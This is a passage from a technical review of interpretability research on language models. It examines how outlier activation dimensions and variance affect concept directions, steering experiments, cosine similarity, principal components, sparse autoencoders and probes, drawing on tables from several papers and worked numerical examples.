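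This comparison controls for size better than Roger's experiment. Each "random" direction was the difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts, and such differences tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. The comparison also held the vector's length constant, so the effect can't come from the vector getting longer. A direction between the averages of two matched groups still had more effect than the random ones.

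A follow-up paper, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), tests whether models respond more to certain directions than to mixtures of them. It summarises the result as an exponent *p*. If *p* = 2, an even mixture of two directions has as much effect as either one alone, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. If *p* is larger, the mixture needs a larger push to have the same effect.

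| Type of direction in Gemma 2-9B | Average *p* |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2.42 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 |
| Directions of highest variance | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The gap is modest, since at *p* = 2.42 an even mixture needs a push only about 6% larger (a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/2.42)). A high *p* doesn't prove that a direction encodes a concept, because searching for directions that maximise it turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. But by this measure, the model's response to the highest-variance directions was no different from its response to random ones, so a large spread of values alone was not enough to make a direction special.

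## Is concept information found mainly in the large directions or the small ones?

Acharya and colleagues collected concept directions from 17 models and measured whether they lie more in the high-variance or low-variance part of the space. They conclude that concepts lie mostly in the low-variance part, the opposite of what we would expect if large values marked well-defined concepts.

"Large" here can mean the *size of a coordinate* at a token, the *variance along a direction*, or the *length of a vector*, which is a single number for the whole token, √(Σ *hᵢ*²).

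### Measuring which way a direction leans

As described at the start, "variance" in this work means the spread of the rows *γ*(*w*) of the unembedding matrix. Let *Σ* be the matrix that Acharya and colleagues compute from those rows, with eigenvectors *u₁*, *u₂*, … ranked from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For a concept direction *v* of length one, the *spectral energy* at *uᵢ* is

*Eᵢ* = (*v·uᵢ*)².

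This is the share of *v*'s squared length that lies along *uᵢ*, so the energies sum to 1.

Acharya and colleagues order the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance and plot cumulative energy against the cumulative share of variance. The *Gini deviation* is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, and it is negative if most of the energy is in low-variance directions. The *spectral centre of mass* is the cumulative share of variance at which the curve reaches half the total energy.

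Suppose three eigenvectors have eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, so they account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance. The concept direction *v* = (1, 2, 2)/3 has energies of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. Its curve passes through (0.6, 0.11), (0.9, 0.56) and (1, 1). The area under it is 0.21 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini deviation is −0.29.

| Direction | Energies | Gini deviation | Centre of mass |
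|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first eigenvector | 1, 0, 0 | +0.20 | 0.30 |
| In proportion to variance | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal in all three | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.75 |
| (1, 2, 2)/3 | 0.11, 0.44, 0.44 | −0.29 | 0.86 |
| All in the last eigenvector | 0, 0, 1 | −0.45 | 0.95 |

A direction whose energy is proportional to the variance scores zero. A random direction spreads its energy evenly on average, so it scores below zero even though it has no bias against high-variance directions. A negative score is therefore weak evidence of such a bias until one compares it with the scores of random directions in the same model.

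### Seventeen models

The 27 concepts are contrasts between paired words. Ten concern verb forms, six concern other grammatical contrasts, seven concern meaning, and four are pairs of languages. For each concept, Acharya and colleagues took the mean-difference direction in the last layer. The Gini deviation averaged −0.282 overall, and its average was negative in all 17 models.

Random directions in the same models scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Concept directions scored only 0.082 lower on average, so about 70% of the headline figure is what a random direction would give. Concept directions lay further into the low-variance part than random ones in 13 models, nine of them Qwen, but not in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral-7B or OLMoE. The effect appeared in four of the eight non-Qwen models, so it may depend heavily on how a developer builds or trains its models.

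| Model | Gini deviation | Centre of mass, concepts | Centre of mass, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.364 | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.359 | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.199 | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.159 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | −0.076 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Average of all 17 | −0.282 | 0.926 | 0.758 |

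In Mistral, concept directions lie further into the low-variance part than random directions do when measured by centre of mass, but not when measured by Gini deviation. In the Llama 3.2 models, concept directions are practically indistinguishable from random ones by centre of mass. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM2, at least half of the concept directions' energy lies in directions that together account for less than a thousandth of the variance.

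Subtracting one word's activations from another's cancels whatever they share, which might remove high-variance components and leave the rest. To check this, Acharya and colleagues also extracted concept directions with sparse autoencoders and linear probes, neither of which subtracts pairs. These directions also scored negative. The autoencoder directions averaged −0.240 in Gemma-2-2B (using the five most relevant features for each concept), −0.276 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.193 in Llama-3.1-8B.

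However, the tests compare those averages with zero, not with random directions. The most negative random score, −0.28, probably belongs to Gemma-2-9B, because random directions have their highest centre of mass in that model. If so, its autoencoder directions are no more concentrated in the low-variance part than random ones are. In that case, the check shows only that scores can be negative without subtraction, not that the gap from random directions remains.

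Other checks support the result better. Adding 15 categories of meaning, such as synonyms, animals and their young, and countries and their languages, left the average for semantic concepts at −0.278. Centring the unembedding matrix or weighting its rows by word frequency made the scores slightly more negative.

The lean also changes with depth. The mean-difference directions for words score about −0.01 at the embedding layer, −0.17 after the first transformer layer and −0.30 near the middle. Random directions average about −0.20, so the concept directions still look roughly random after one layer.

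### Why contrasts between output rows lean the other way

A concept also has a direction in the unembedding matrix, the average difference between the rows of the paired words. In the four models Acharya and colleagues tested, these directions scored between +0.046 and +0.103. They interpret the contrast as a rotation, with the vocabulary storing concepts along high-variance directions and the model moving them into low-variance directions as it processes text.

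Part of the difference arises because *Σ* summarises the spread of the same rows that the row contrasts are taken from. The difference between two random rows tends to be large where the rows spread widely, so its energy should be roughly proportional to the variance, which gives a score near zero. Random pairs of tokens averaged between −0.07 and −0.12. The concept pairs still score clearly higher, so these contrasts do seem to lie along the unembedding matrix's main axes. But a fair baseline is about −0.1 for a row contrast and about −0.2 for an activation direction.

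There is also a reason to expect the two kinds of direction to lean opposite ways, with no need for a separate rotation. Moving the final vector by *δ* changes the score of token *w* by *γ*(*w*)·*δ*. Averaged over the vocabulary, the squared change is *δ*ᵀ*Σδ* (leaving out the small constant on *Σ*'s diagonal). Suppose the model needs to raise "queen" relative to "king" by a set amount while disturbing all other scores as little as possible. If *c* is the difference between their two rows, the best choice is

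*δ* ∝ *Σ*⁻¹*c*.

Multiplying by *Σ*⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance components, as it did for the classifier direction in the previous section. In the three-dimensional example, *c* = (2, 1, 1) has a Gini deviation of +0.02, while *Σ*⁻¹*c* = (1/3, 1/3, 1) has a Gini deviation of −0.37. The same concept is now weighted strongly towards the low-variance components, only because this weighting efficiently changes a few scores and leaves the rest alone.

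Acharya and colleagues tested whether this kind of rescaling helps carry a concept from one language to another. Rescaling beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases with the real eigenvectors and 51.0% with random ones, so *Σ*'s particular directions gave no measurable help with that task. This doesn't rule out the argument above, which concerns a single model's output scores.

### Low variance in which vectors?

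A direction can have low variance in the unembedding matrix but large activations. For example, a coordinate might have activations around 60 while every token's row of the unembedding matrix has an entry near 0.001 there. Because the rows barely vary in that coordinate, it is a low-variance direction under *Σ*, even though it is an outlier dimension by activation size. If its average activation also differed slightly between two classes, the mean-difference direction could put much of its weight on it. A concept in the "low-variance" part could therefore lie partly in an outlier dimension.

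Whether this happens is unknown. Some last-layer outliers clearly do not fit the description. Macocco and colleagues found that Pythia's last-layer outliers contribute about as much to the scores of common tokens as all the other dimensions combined. Measuring how much of each concept direction's energy falls on activation outliers, for the same 27 concepts, would settle the question.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) does use the variance of activations. It trains steering vectors to study reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. These vectors have only about 1–2% of their energy in the tenth of directions along which activations vary most, compared with about 10% for a random direction. In this case, effective steering evidently depends little on the directions of highest variance.

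But a steering vector optimised for a task is not a concept direction such as gender. Training may also avoid high-variance directions simply because a push of a given size can have less effect where values already vary widely. The paper distinguishes variance from sensitivity, which is how much a small push changes the output, and notes that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity.

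The choice of input could also matter. The mean-difference directions in *Concepts Whisper* come from isolated words. An isolated word is at or near the first position, where many models create massive activations, and it has no sentence to influence its meaning. Adding a start token before each word changed the results in *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), whose method for detecting concepts from isolated words found all 175 test concepts in Gemma 3-4B with the token and 137 without it.

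### Which part does more damage when pushed?

If grammar depends on high-variance directions and meaning on low-variance ones, steering along the high-variance part of a concept vector should disrupt fluency more. Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into its components along the top 10% of *Σ*'s eigenvectors, the bottom 10% and the rest. They added one component at a time at four layers between 50% and 87% of the model's depth and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

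The first version of the paper reported these results at selected strengths:

| Model | Strength *α* | Perplexity rise, high-variance part | Perplexity rise, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

The high-variance part did more damage in three of the five models, and there was no reliable difference in the other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. The comparison also depends heavily on strength. At *α* = 20, the low-variance part raised Qwen's perplexity by 197,000% and the high-variance part raised it by 82%. Acharya and colleagues chose the strengths in the table after seeing all the results.

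The revised paper limits the comparison to strengths at which both versions of the model still work well enough to interpret. There, the high-variance part does significantly more damage in four of the five models, and the result for Mistral remains undetermined. The difference is significant in seven of 13 combinations of model and strength, without a correction for the number of tests.

Given the definition of *Σ*, we would expect this asymmetry near the output whatever the directions encode. For a push of fixed length, the average squared change in the vocabulary's scores is proportional to the variance along the push. In Gemma-2-2B, the top tenth of directions holds 39.8% of the variance and the bottom tenth holds 1.6%, so this change would be about 25 times larger for a push spread evenly over the top tenth than for one spread evenly over the bottom tenth. Pushes at earlier layers go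 through more processing before the output, which may be why the pattern is not universal.

Low damage is also poor evidence that a concept is present, since a push that did nothing would cause no damage. A better measure is how much the concept changes for a given loss of fluency.

Acharya and colleagues tested more directly what the large and small directions contain. They took activations for 6,585 words in English sentences, kept only the components in the top or bottom tenth of directions, and trained classifiers to identify each word's part of speech from 13 categories, such as noun and verb.

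| Model | Top tenth | Bottom tenth | Random tenth | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 81.3% |
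| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 78.7% |

The tenth of the directions with the most variance predicts grammatical category better than the bottom tenth in six of the eight models, by at most 5.2 points. On Chinese text, the bottom tenth does better in both models tested, by 5.1 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 1.3 in Qwen3-4B. Any random tenth of the directions gives similar accuracy, and all of these subsets are far less accurate than the full vector. Information about grammatical category is spread slightly unevenly over the whole space, even though the top tenth has 10 to 25 times as much variance as the bottom.

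The original concepts also fit poorly with the idea that grammar is found mainly in the high-variance directions and meaning in the low-variance ones. Sixteen of the 27 are grammatical, such as verb forms, and their directions lean towards the low-variance subspace about as much as those of the semantic concepts do. Probing for meaning in the same two subspaces would show whether it is distributed differently from part of speech.

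### Keeping the signs and discarding the sizes

Variance is measured across a whole set of vectors. To test whether the size of individual coordinates within a vector matters, Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every positive entry of the final vector with +1 and every negative entry with −1, then applied the unembedding matrix as usual. An outlier of 60 and an ordinary value of 0.2 both become +1.

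They ran 200 prompts through each of four models. The unaltered vector scores 100% in every case, so the reference token is evidently the model's own top prediction rather than the actual next word. The table shows how often that token still ranked first or in the top five once the vector was altered.

| Model | Signs of all dimensions: first | Among first five | Signs of the 800 largest: first | Among first five |
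|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 93.5% | 75.5% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52% | 80% | 64% | 89% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42% | 67% | 48.5% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 75.5% |

Randomly shuffling the signs across dimensions reduced every top-five score to zero. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the signs carry the content, while the sizes reflect how strong the signal is.

The 56–94% range for the first five is impressive, but the model's first choice changed for between 35% and 64% of prompts, so sizes evidently matter for choosing among plausible words. The right half of the table also shows that sizes contain useful information, because using them only to select 800 dimensions improves or roughly matches the result. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the small dimensions as noise. That is true when they are given the same weight as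 the large ones, but they have little weight in the real vector.

Geometry explains much of what survives when a vector is reduced to its signs. The cosine between a vector and its signs equals the average absolute entry divided by the root-mean-square. For entries that follow a bell curve around zero, this is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the sign vector points in roughly the same direction as the original. Outliers lower the cosine. In the eight-entry vector with one value of 60, it is 7.7/21.2 = 0.36.

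If the activations were bell-shaped, the result would still be 0.80 after randomly rotating the whole space and adjusting the unembedding matrix to match. So the experiment doesn't show that the model's own coordinates are special units of meaning. Repeating it in randomly rotated coordinates would test that. The random reassignment of signs can't, because it destroys the vector's direction.

The result suggests that the *extreme* part of an outlier's size is not essential to the broad ranking of next tokens. The 800 largest dimensions are hardly outliers, since they make up 31% of the coordinates in the two 4-billion-parameter models. That is a much larger share than the 100 of 2,304 dimensions that Roh and colleagues selected as domain-critical.

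Nalagatla and colleagues also looked for concepts in the signs of coordinates. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or metals, they found the coordinates whose signs best distinguished example words from the rest of the vocabulary. Counting how many of these signs a word matched identified the concept's words almost perfectly. Signs in the embedding matrix, before any layer has run, worked about as well, so much of this result may come from similarity between words that is already in the embeddings. Detection in running text was good but less exact.

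To test whether the model uses these patterns, the researchers reversed the signs of a concept's coordinates during a run. The scores of the concept's words usually fell by 5 to 24 points. As a control, they reversed another concept's coordinates, excluding any that the two concepts shared. This usually lowered the scores by less than 1 point, though by up to 3.5 in Gemma. The control is better than a random set of coordinates because those selected for concepts tend to be larger than average. The effect appeared only after the researchers reversed roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. Here too, the larger coordinates seem to matter more, but as a large group, and no single extreme dimension produced the effect.

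### The length of the whole vector

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted sentiment, truthfulness or toxicity from the full activation vector, from the same vector scaled to length one, or from its original length alone.

| Model and task | Full vector | Scaled to length one | Length only |
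|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, CivilComments (toxicity) | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

Scaling the activation vectors to length one never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 points, and accuracy using length alone stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both results held even in Gemma, where the vector length at the last token of a prompt varies by about 50% between texts, compared with under 10% in the other models.

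Scaling a vector to unit length divides every coordinate by the same number, so a probe can still use the outlier. In a vector with one entry of 60 and others near 0.3, the outlier becomes almost 1 and the others about 0.005. The scaling result is therefore not evidence against outlier dimensions. The length-only result is a little more informative. If one outlier made up most of the length and its size differed between positive and negative reviews, the length would differ too. A single dominant dimension therefore probably did not encode these concepts by its magnitude, although it could have encoded them by its sign.

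Aparin and Gaintseva then steered the models while controlling angle and length separately. If *r* is the vector's original length, *s* the mean-difference direction and *v* the direction of everything else in the vector, the steered vector is

*βr*(*γs* + √(1 − *γ*²)*v*).

*γ* is the cosine between the new vector and the concept direction, and *β* changes only the length. At *γ* = 0.5, raising *β* from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity from 8.0 to 6.2 times its normal level. The average improvement in the target behaviour, such as more positive continuations, changed little, from 6.7 to 7.3 points. At *γ* = 0.7, perplexity fell from 152 to 84 times normal, but the model has lost most of its fluency at either level. At the gentler setting of *γ* = 0.3, length had almost no effect on perplexity or the target behaviour.

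Length can affect the output even though each layer normalises its input. Lengthening a vector doesn't change the next layer's normalised input, but it makes that layer's output a smaller share of the running sum. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer vector leaves more capacity for information other than the steered concept.

They also moved the steered vectors sideways, keeping length and *γ* fixed. A shift of 0.2 radians along directions of high activation variance raised perplexity by 32–43%, compared with 15–21% along random directions. Each figure averages only two cases, but the results suggest that high-variance directions do matter for fluent text.

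Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the effects of rotating and rescaling vectors by the same distance. They applied each change at every token in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, where vectors typically have lengths of 15 to 25. Moving vectors a distance of 5 by rotation raised the prediction loss by 3.76, which multiplies perplexity by about 43, while rescaling raised it by 0.70, which doubles perplexity.

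When a vector has an outlier, rescaling and random rotation can move it the same distance but affect its small coordinates very differently. If the earlier vector of length 60 moves by 6, rescaling changes the 60 to 66 and an entry of 0.3 to 0.33. A random rotation leaves the outlier at about 59.7 but shifts each of the seven other entries by about 2.3, several times their original size. Normalisation passes on only the proportions between coordinates, which rescaling preserves and rotation changes greatly. Useful information in the small coordinates would explain why rotation does more damage, but so would any sufficiently large disturbance to the layers' inputs.

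Subject–verb agreement gave the opposite result. The model normally preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair 89.5% of the time. This fell to 69.1% after rescaling by a distance of 5, but only to 87.9% after rotation. Vardhan and Teja argue that vector length helps the model use grammatical structure. As support, they report that the length of a token's activation vector correlates with the token's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, but the correlation is only 0.142, which accounts for 2% of the variation. Their probes identified parts of speech with 81.6% accuracy from direction alone and 29.7% from length alone, where chance was 16.7%, which suggests that grammatical category is readable mainly from direction.

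The method may partly explain the agreement result. Each rescaling was randomly chosen to be an increase or a decrease. If the two sentences in a pair received opposite changes, their probabilities could differ for reasons unrelated to grammar.

The findings also don't carry over well to other models. OPT-1.3B showed the same large gap in prediction loss, but in TinyLlama-1.1B small rescalings did about five times more harm than rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect the difference comes from TinyLlama's use of RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. But both normalisers cancel a uniform change of length, so this choice alone does not explain the reversal.

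## How do outlier dimensions distort the measurements used to find concepts?

Claims about where a model stores a concept usually depend on a measurement, such as the similarity of two vectors, the main axis of a set of activations, the weights of a probe, or the difference between two averages. A single outlier dimension can largely determine any of these measurements, even if that dimension has nothing to do with the concept.

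### Similarity scores

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

If two unrelated vectors each have 1,000 ordinary coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, plus one extra coordinate that equals 100 in both, their dot product is about 100² = 10,000, because the products of the ordinary coordinates nearly cancel. Each squared length is about 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so the cosine similarity is about 10,000/11,000, or 0.91. Without the shared coordinate, it would be 0, give or take 0.03.

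If the extra coordinate is the same in every vector, it raises all the scores but mostly keeps their order. If it varies, it can change the order too:

| Pair | Extra coordinate, both vectors | Cosine without it | Cosine with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Related | 100 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated | 50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Related | 50 | 0.6 | 0.89 |

The related pair in the last row scores lower than the unrelated pair in the first.

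Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in four early transformers with 768 dimensions each. They split the cosine into each coordinate's contribution, *uᵢvᵢ* / (|*u*||*v*|), and averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimensions that contributed most, which they call rogue dimensions, and recomputed the cosines. The last two columns of the table give the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones account for. The table also includes GloVe and Word2Vec, two sets of fixed word vectors, for comparison.

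| Model (final layer) | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | Variance accounted for, top one removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 0.370 | 69% | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97% | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

In XLNet, the cosine similarity between two vectors effectively compares their values in a single dimension. GPT-2's top dimension behaves more like a constant, since removing it greatly lowers the similarity scores but leaves the ranking of vector pairs fairly similar. The next two dimensions change that ranking.

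The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, where LLaMA2-7B also has its massive activations. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A researcher who grouped tokens by similarity could easily mistake this similarity for shared meaning.

Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with people's ratings of how similar or related the words are. They also tried standardising the vectors first, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

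*zᵢ* = (*hᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*.

Standardising improved agreement with the human ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Earlier researchers had found little agreement in the final layers and concluded that these layers were too specialised in predicting words to represent general meaning. After standardising, agreement in the later layers was about as high as in the middle ones, or higher. Subtracting the mean alone did not fix the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their rogue dimensions also vary widely.

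A standardised rogue dimension has about the same weight as any of the other 767, so the better agreement must come almost entirely from the ordinary dimensions, which evidently contain plenty of information about word meaning. The rogue dimensions might contain some too, but without standardisation their size obscures the information in the others.

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, tested how outlier dimensions affect the matching of sentences in 36 languages with their English translations. In XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.92, and one dimension contributes 0.77 of that. Zeroing this dimension in the finished sentence vectors raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.0%, probably because its value is similar in most sentences and rarely changes which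 sentence ranks first. Zeroing 18 large dimensions raised accuracy to 60.1%.

The effect also depends on the texts. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), the rank correlation between LLaMA2's similarity scores before and after standardising was 0.96 for one set of English sentences and 0.65 for another.

### Why a dimension can dominate similarity but hardly affect the output

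Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed each dimension in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly large effect on the output. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them barely changed those probabilities, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

This seems to contradict *BERT Busters*, in which Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing outliers did severe damage. But they removed them from every layer at once. Removing a single dimension from all 12 layers of RoBERTa raised its loss on hidden words from 1.99 to 5.23. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one late layer at a time, which leaves few later layers where errors can build up.

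The two papers also make different comparisons. Suppose zeroing one dimension changes the output 20 times as much as zeroing any of the other 767. That dimension is far more important than a random one, but its share of the total influence is only 20/787, or 2.5%, which looks negligible beside a 76% share of the similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel report that rogue dimensions often affect the output more than other dimensions, so the results are compatible.

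Even among outliers, size is a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy depends on a dimension. Of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied, OPT-13B has the most extreme last-layer outliers, on average 29 standard deviations above the mean absolute activation, yet zeroing them barely lowers its accuracy. Zeroing Qwen-14B's outliers does far more harm, though they average only 8.8 standard deviations above the mean.

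### Negation in four languages

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026) shows how an outlier can distort a comparison of concept directions. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues tested whether six models represent negation in the same way across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain a negation, and computed the mean-difference direction from the model's activations while it was translating. They then measured the cosine between the four languages' directions.

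In each Gemma model, one coordinate of these directions was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the median coordinate. The Qwen and Llama models had no such coordinate.

| Model | Largest coordinate compared with median | Its share of the direction's squared length | Average cosine between languages | Cosine with that coordinate zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 525× | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
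| Gemma-3-4B | 2,093× | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,198× | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54× | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 166× | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38× | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

In the raw scores, the two larger Gemma models appear to have nearly identical negation directions in all four languages, while Qwen and Llama do not. With the outlier zeroed, all six models score between 0.64 and 0.68. Nguyen and colleagues therefore zero the outlier coordinates in the Gemma models before comparing directions.

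The numbers follow from the definition of the cosine. If one coordinate has the same sign in two directions and makes up shares *ρ₁* and *ρ₂* of their squared lengths, and the remaining coordinates have a cosine of *c*, then

cosine = √(*ρ₁ρ₂*) + *c*√((1 − *ρ₁*)(1 − *ρ₂*)).

When both shares are 0.9 and *c* = 0.643, the formula gives 0.96, as in Gemma-3-4B. It would still give 0.9 if the rest of the two directions were unrelated. With shares of 0.2% and 52.7%, the smallest and largest in Gemma-3-1B, it gives about 0.47. So an outlier can also hide a similarity when it is large in one direction and small in the other.

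Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the outlier helps to control negation. Adding the English negation direction to Gemma-3-4B's activations made the model translate 98% of affirmative English sentences as negative ones, and subtracting it removed the negation in 88% of cases. They then zeroed the outlier in the direction, rescaled the direction to its original length, and repeated the steering within and across languages. The success rate changed on average by 0.7 percentage points in the 1B model, 0.4 in the 4B and 0.5 in the 12B, and never by more than 4. They conclude that the outlier has no causal importance for negation.

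Stretching the vector back to its original length after removing the outlier also strengthens the remaining coordinates, which makes the test harder to interpret. If the outlier holds 90% of the squared length, stretching multiplies every other coordinate by 1/√0.1, or about 3.2, so the result shows only that those coordinates are enough at about three times their usual strength. Repeating the test without stretching, and steering with the outlier alone, would show whether the outlier contributes anything at the original strength.

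Still, an outlier dimension can evidently account for most of a mean-difference direction's length even when the model doesn't need that dimension for the concept. The same could be true of the large gender direction that Roger found in GPT-2.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis is the standard method for finding high-variance directions, and researchers also use it to plot activations. One massive activation can dominate the first component, the direction of greatest variance.

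Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and each token's activation has 4,096 dimensions. In one dimension, the first token has a value of 2,500 and all the others are 0. The variance of that dimension is 0.001 × 0.999 × 2,500², or about 6,244. If the other 4,095 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 0.3, their variances add up to about 369. The first principal component then accounts for about 94% of the variance, but it only separates the first token from the other 999.

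*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves a general version for vectors whose mean has not been subtracted. If *M* is the squared length of the huge vector and *R* is the sum of the other vectors' squared lengths, the first component's share is at least *M*/(*M* + *R*).

Leaving out the first token, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) does for its plots, is a common remedy, but it doesn't always work. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that it lowered the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

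Standardising is another option, but it works badly while the spike is still in the data. In the example, the spike gives its dimension a standard deviation of 79, so standardising would shrink an ordinary variation of 0.3 in that dimension to 0.004, nearly erasing any information there. Removing the spiking tokens before computing the means and standard deviations works better.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, the networks that rebuild activations from a dictionary of candidate concepts. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of the variance lay along the first component. The autoencoders left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained.

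Outliers also affected which dictionary entries looked important. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, then trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked entries had no counterpart in the second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 random entries. An autoencoder can reconstruct the dominant component by combining several entries that each point partly along it and whose other parts cancel out. Removing one of these entries breaks the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions, so the entry looks important even if it matches no concept. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant component before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries had counterparts in other runs.

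### Probes and mean differences

Most probes have a penalty on large weights, which keeps them from fitting noise. The usual penalty, *λ* times the sum of the squared weights, favours dimensions with large values. For a change of one standard deviation to move the probe's score by 1, a dimension with a standard deviation of 50 needs a weight of about 1/50, while one with a standard deviation of 0.3 needs about 1/0.3. The penalty on the second weight is nearly 28,000 times larger, even if both dimensions separate the classes equally well.

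For a probe trained with squared error on two equally common classes, the weights are proportional to

(*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹*δ*,

where *Σ* is the covariance within each class, *δ* is the difference between the class averages and *I* is the identity matrix. The earlier two-coordinate example had variances of 100 and 1 and *δ* = (6, 2). With no penalty, the weights are (0.06, 2), so the probe relies on the small, clean coordinate. With *λ* = 100 they are (0.030, 0.020), and the large, noisy coordinate has the greater weight. As *λ* grows, the probe's direction approaches *δ*. Two probes trained on the same activations can therefore point to different dimensions because of a setting that has nothing to do with the model.

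Standardising the activations before training removes this preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardises for this reason, using means and standard deviations computed only from the training examples. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised coordinates, and dividing each weight by *σᵢ* gives the probe's direction in the original activations.

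Mean-difference vectors have no penalty, but chance differences can swamp them. With 150 separate examples per class, a dimension with a standard deviation of 50 will typically differ between the classes by 50 × √(2/150), or 5.8, even if it is unrelated to the concept. A real shift of 0.3 in each of 100 ordinary dimensions adds up to a length of only 3. The chance difference would then make up most of the vector's length. (This can't be the whole story in the larger Gemma models, since chance would not push the outlier the same way in four languages.)

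Standardising each coordinate before taking the difference makes the outlier's chance error no larger than any other coordinate's. A more direct check is to zero the outlier's entry in the vector and see whether steering still works.

### Controls for removal and steering

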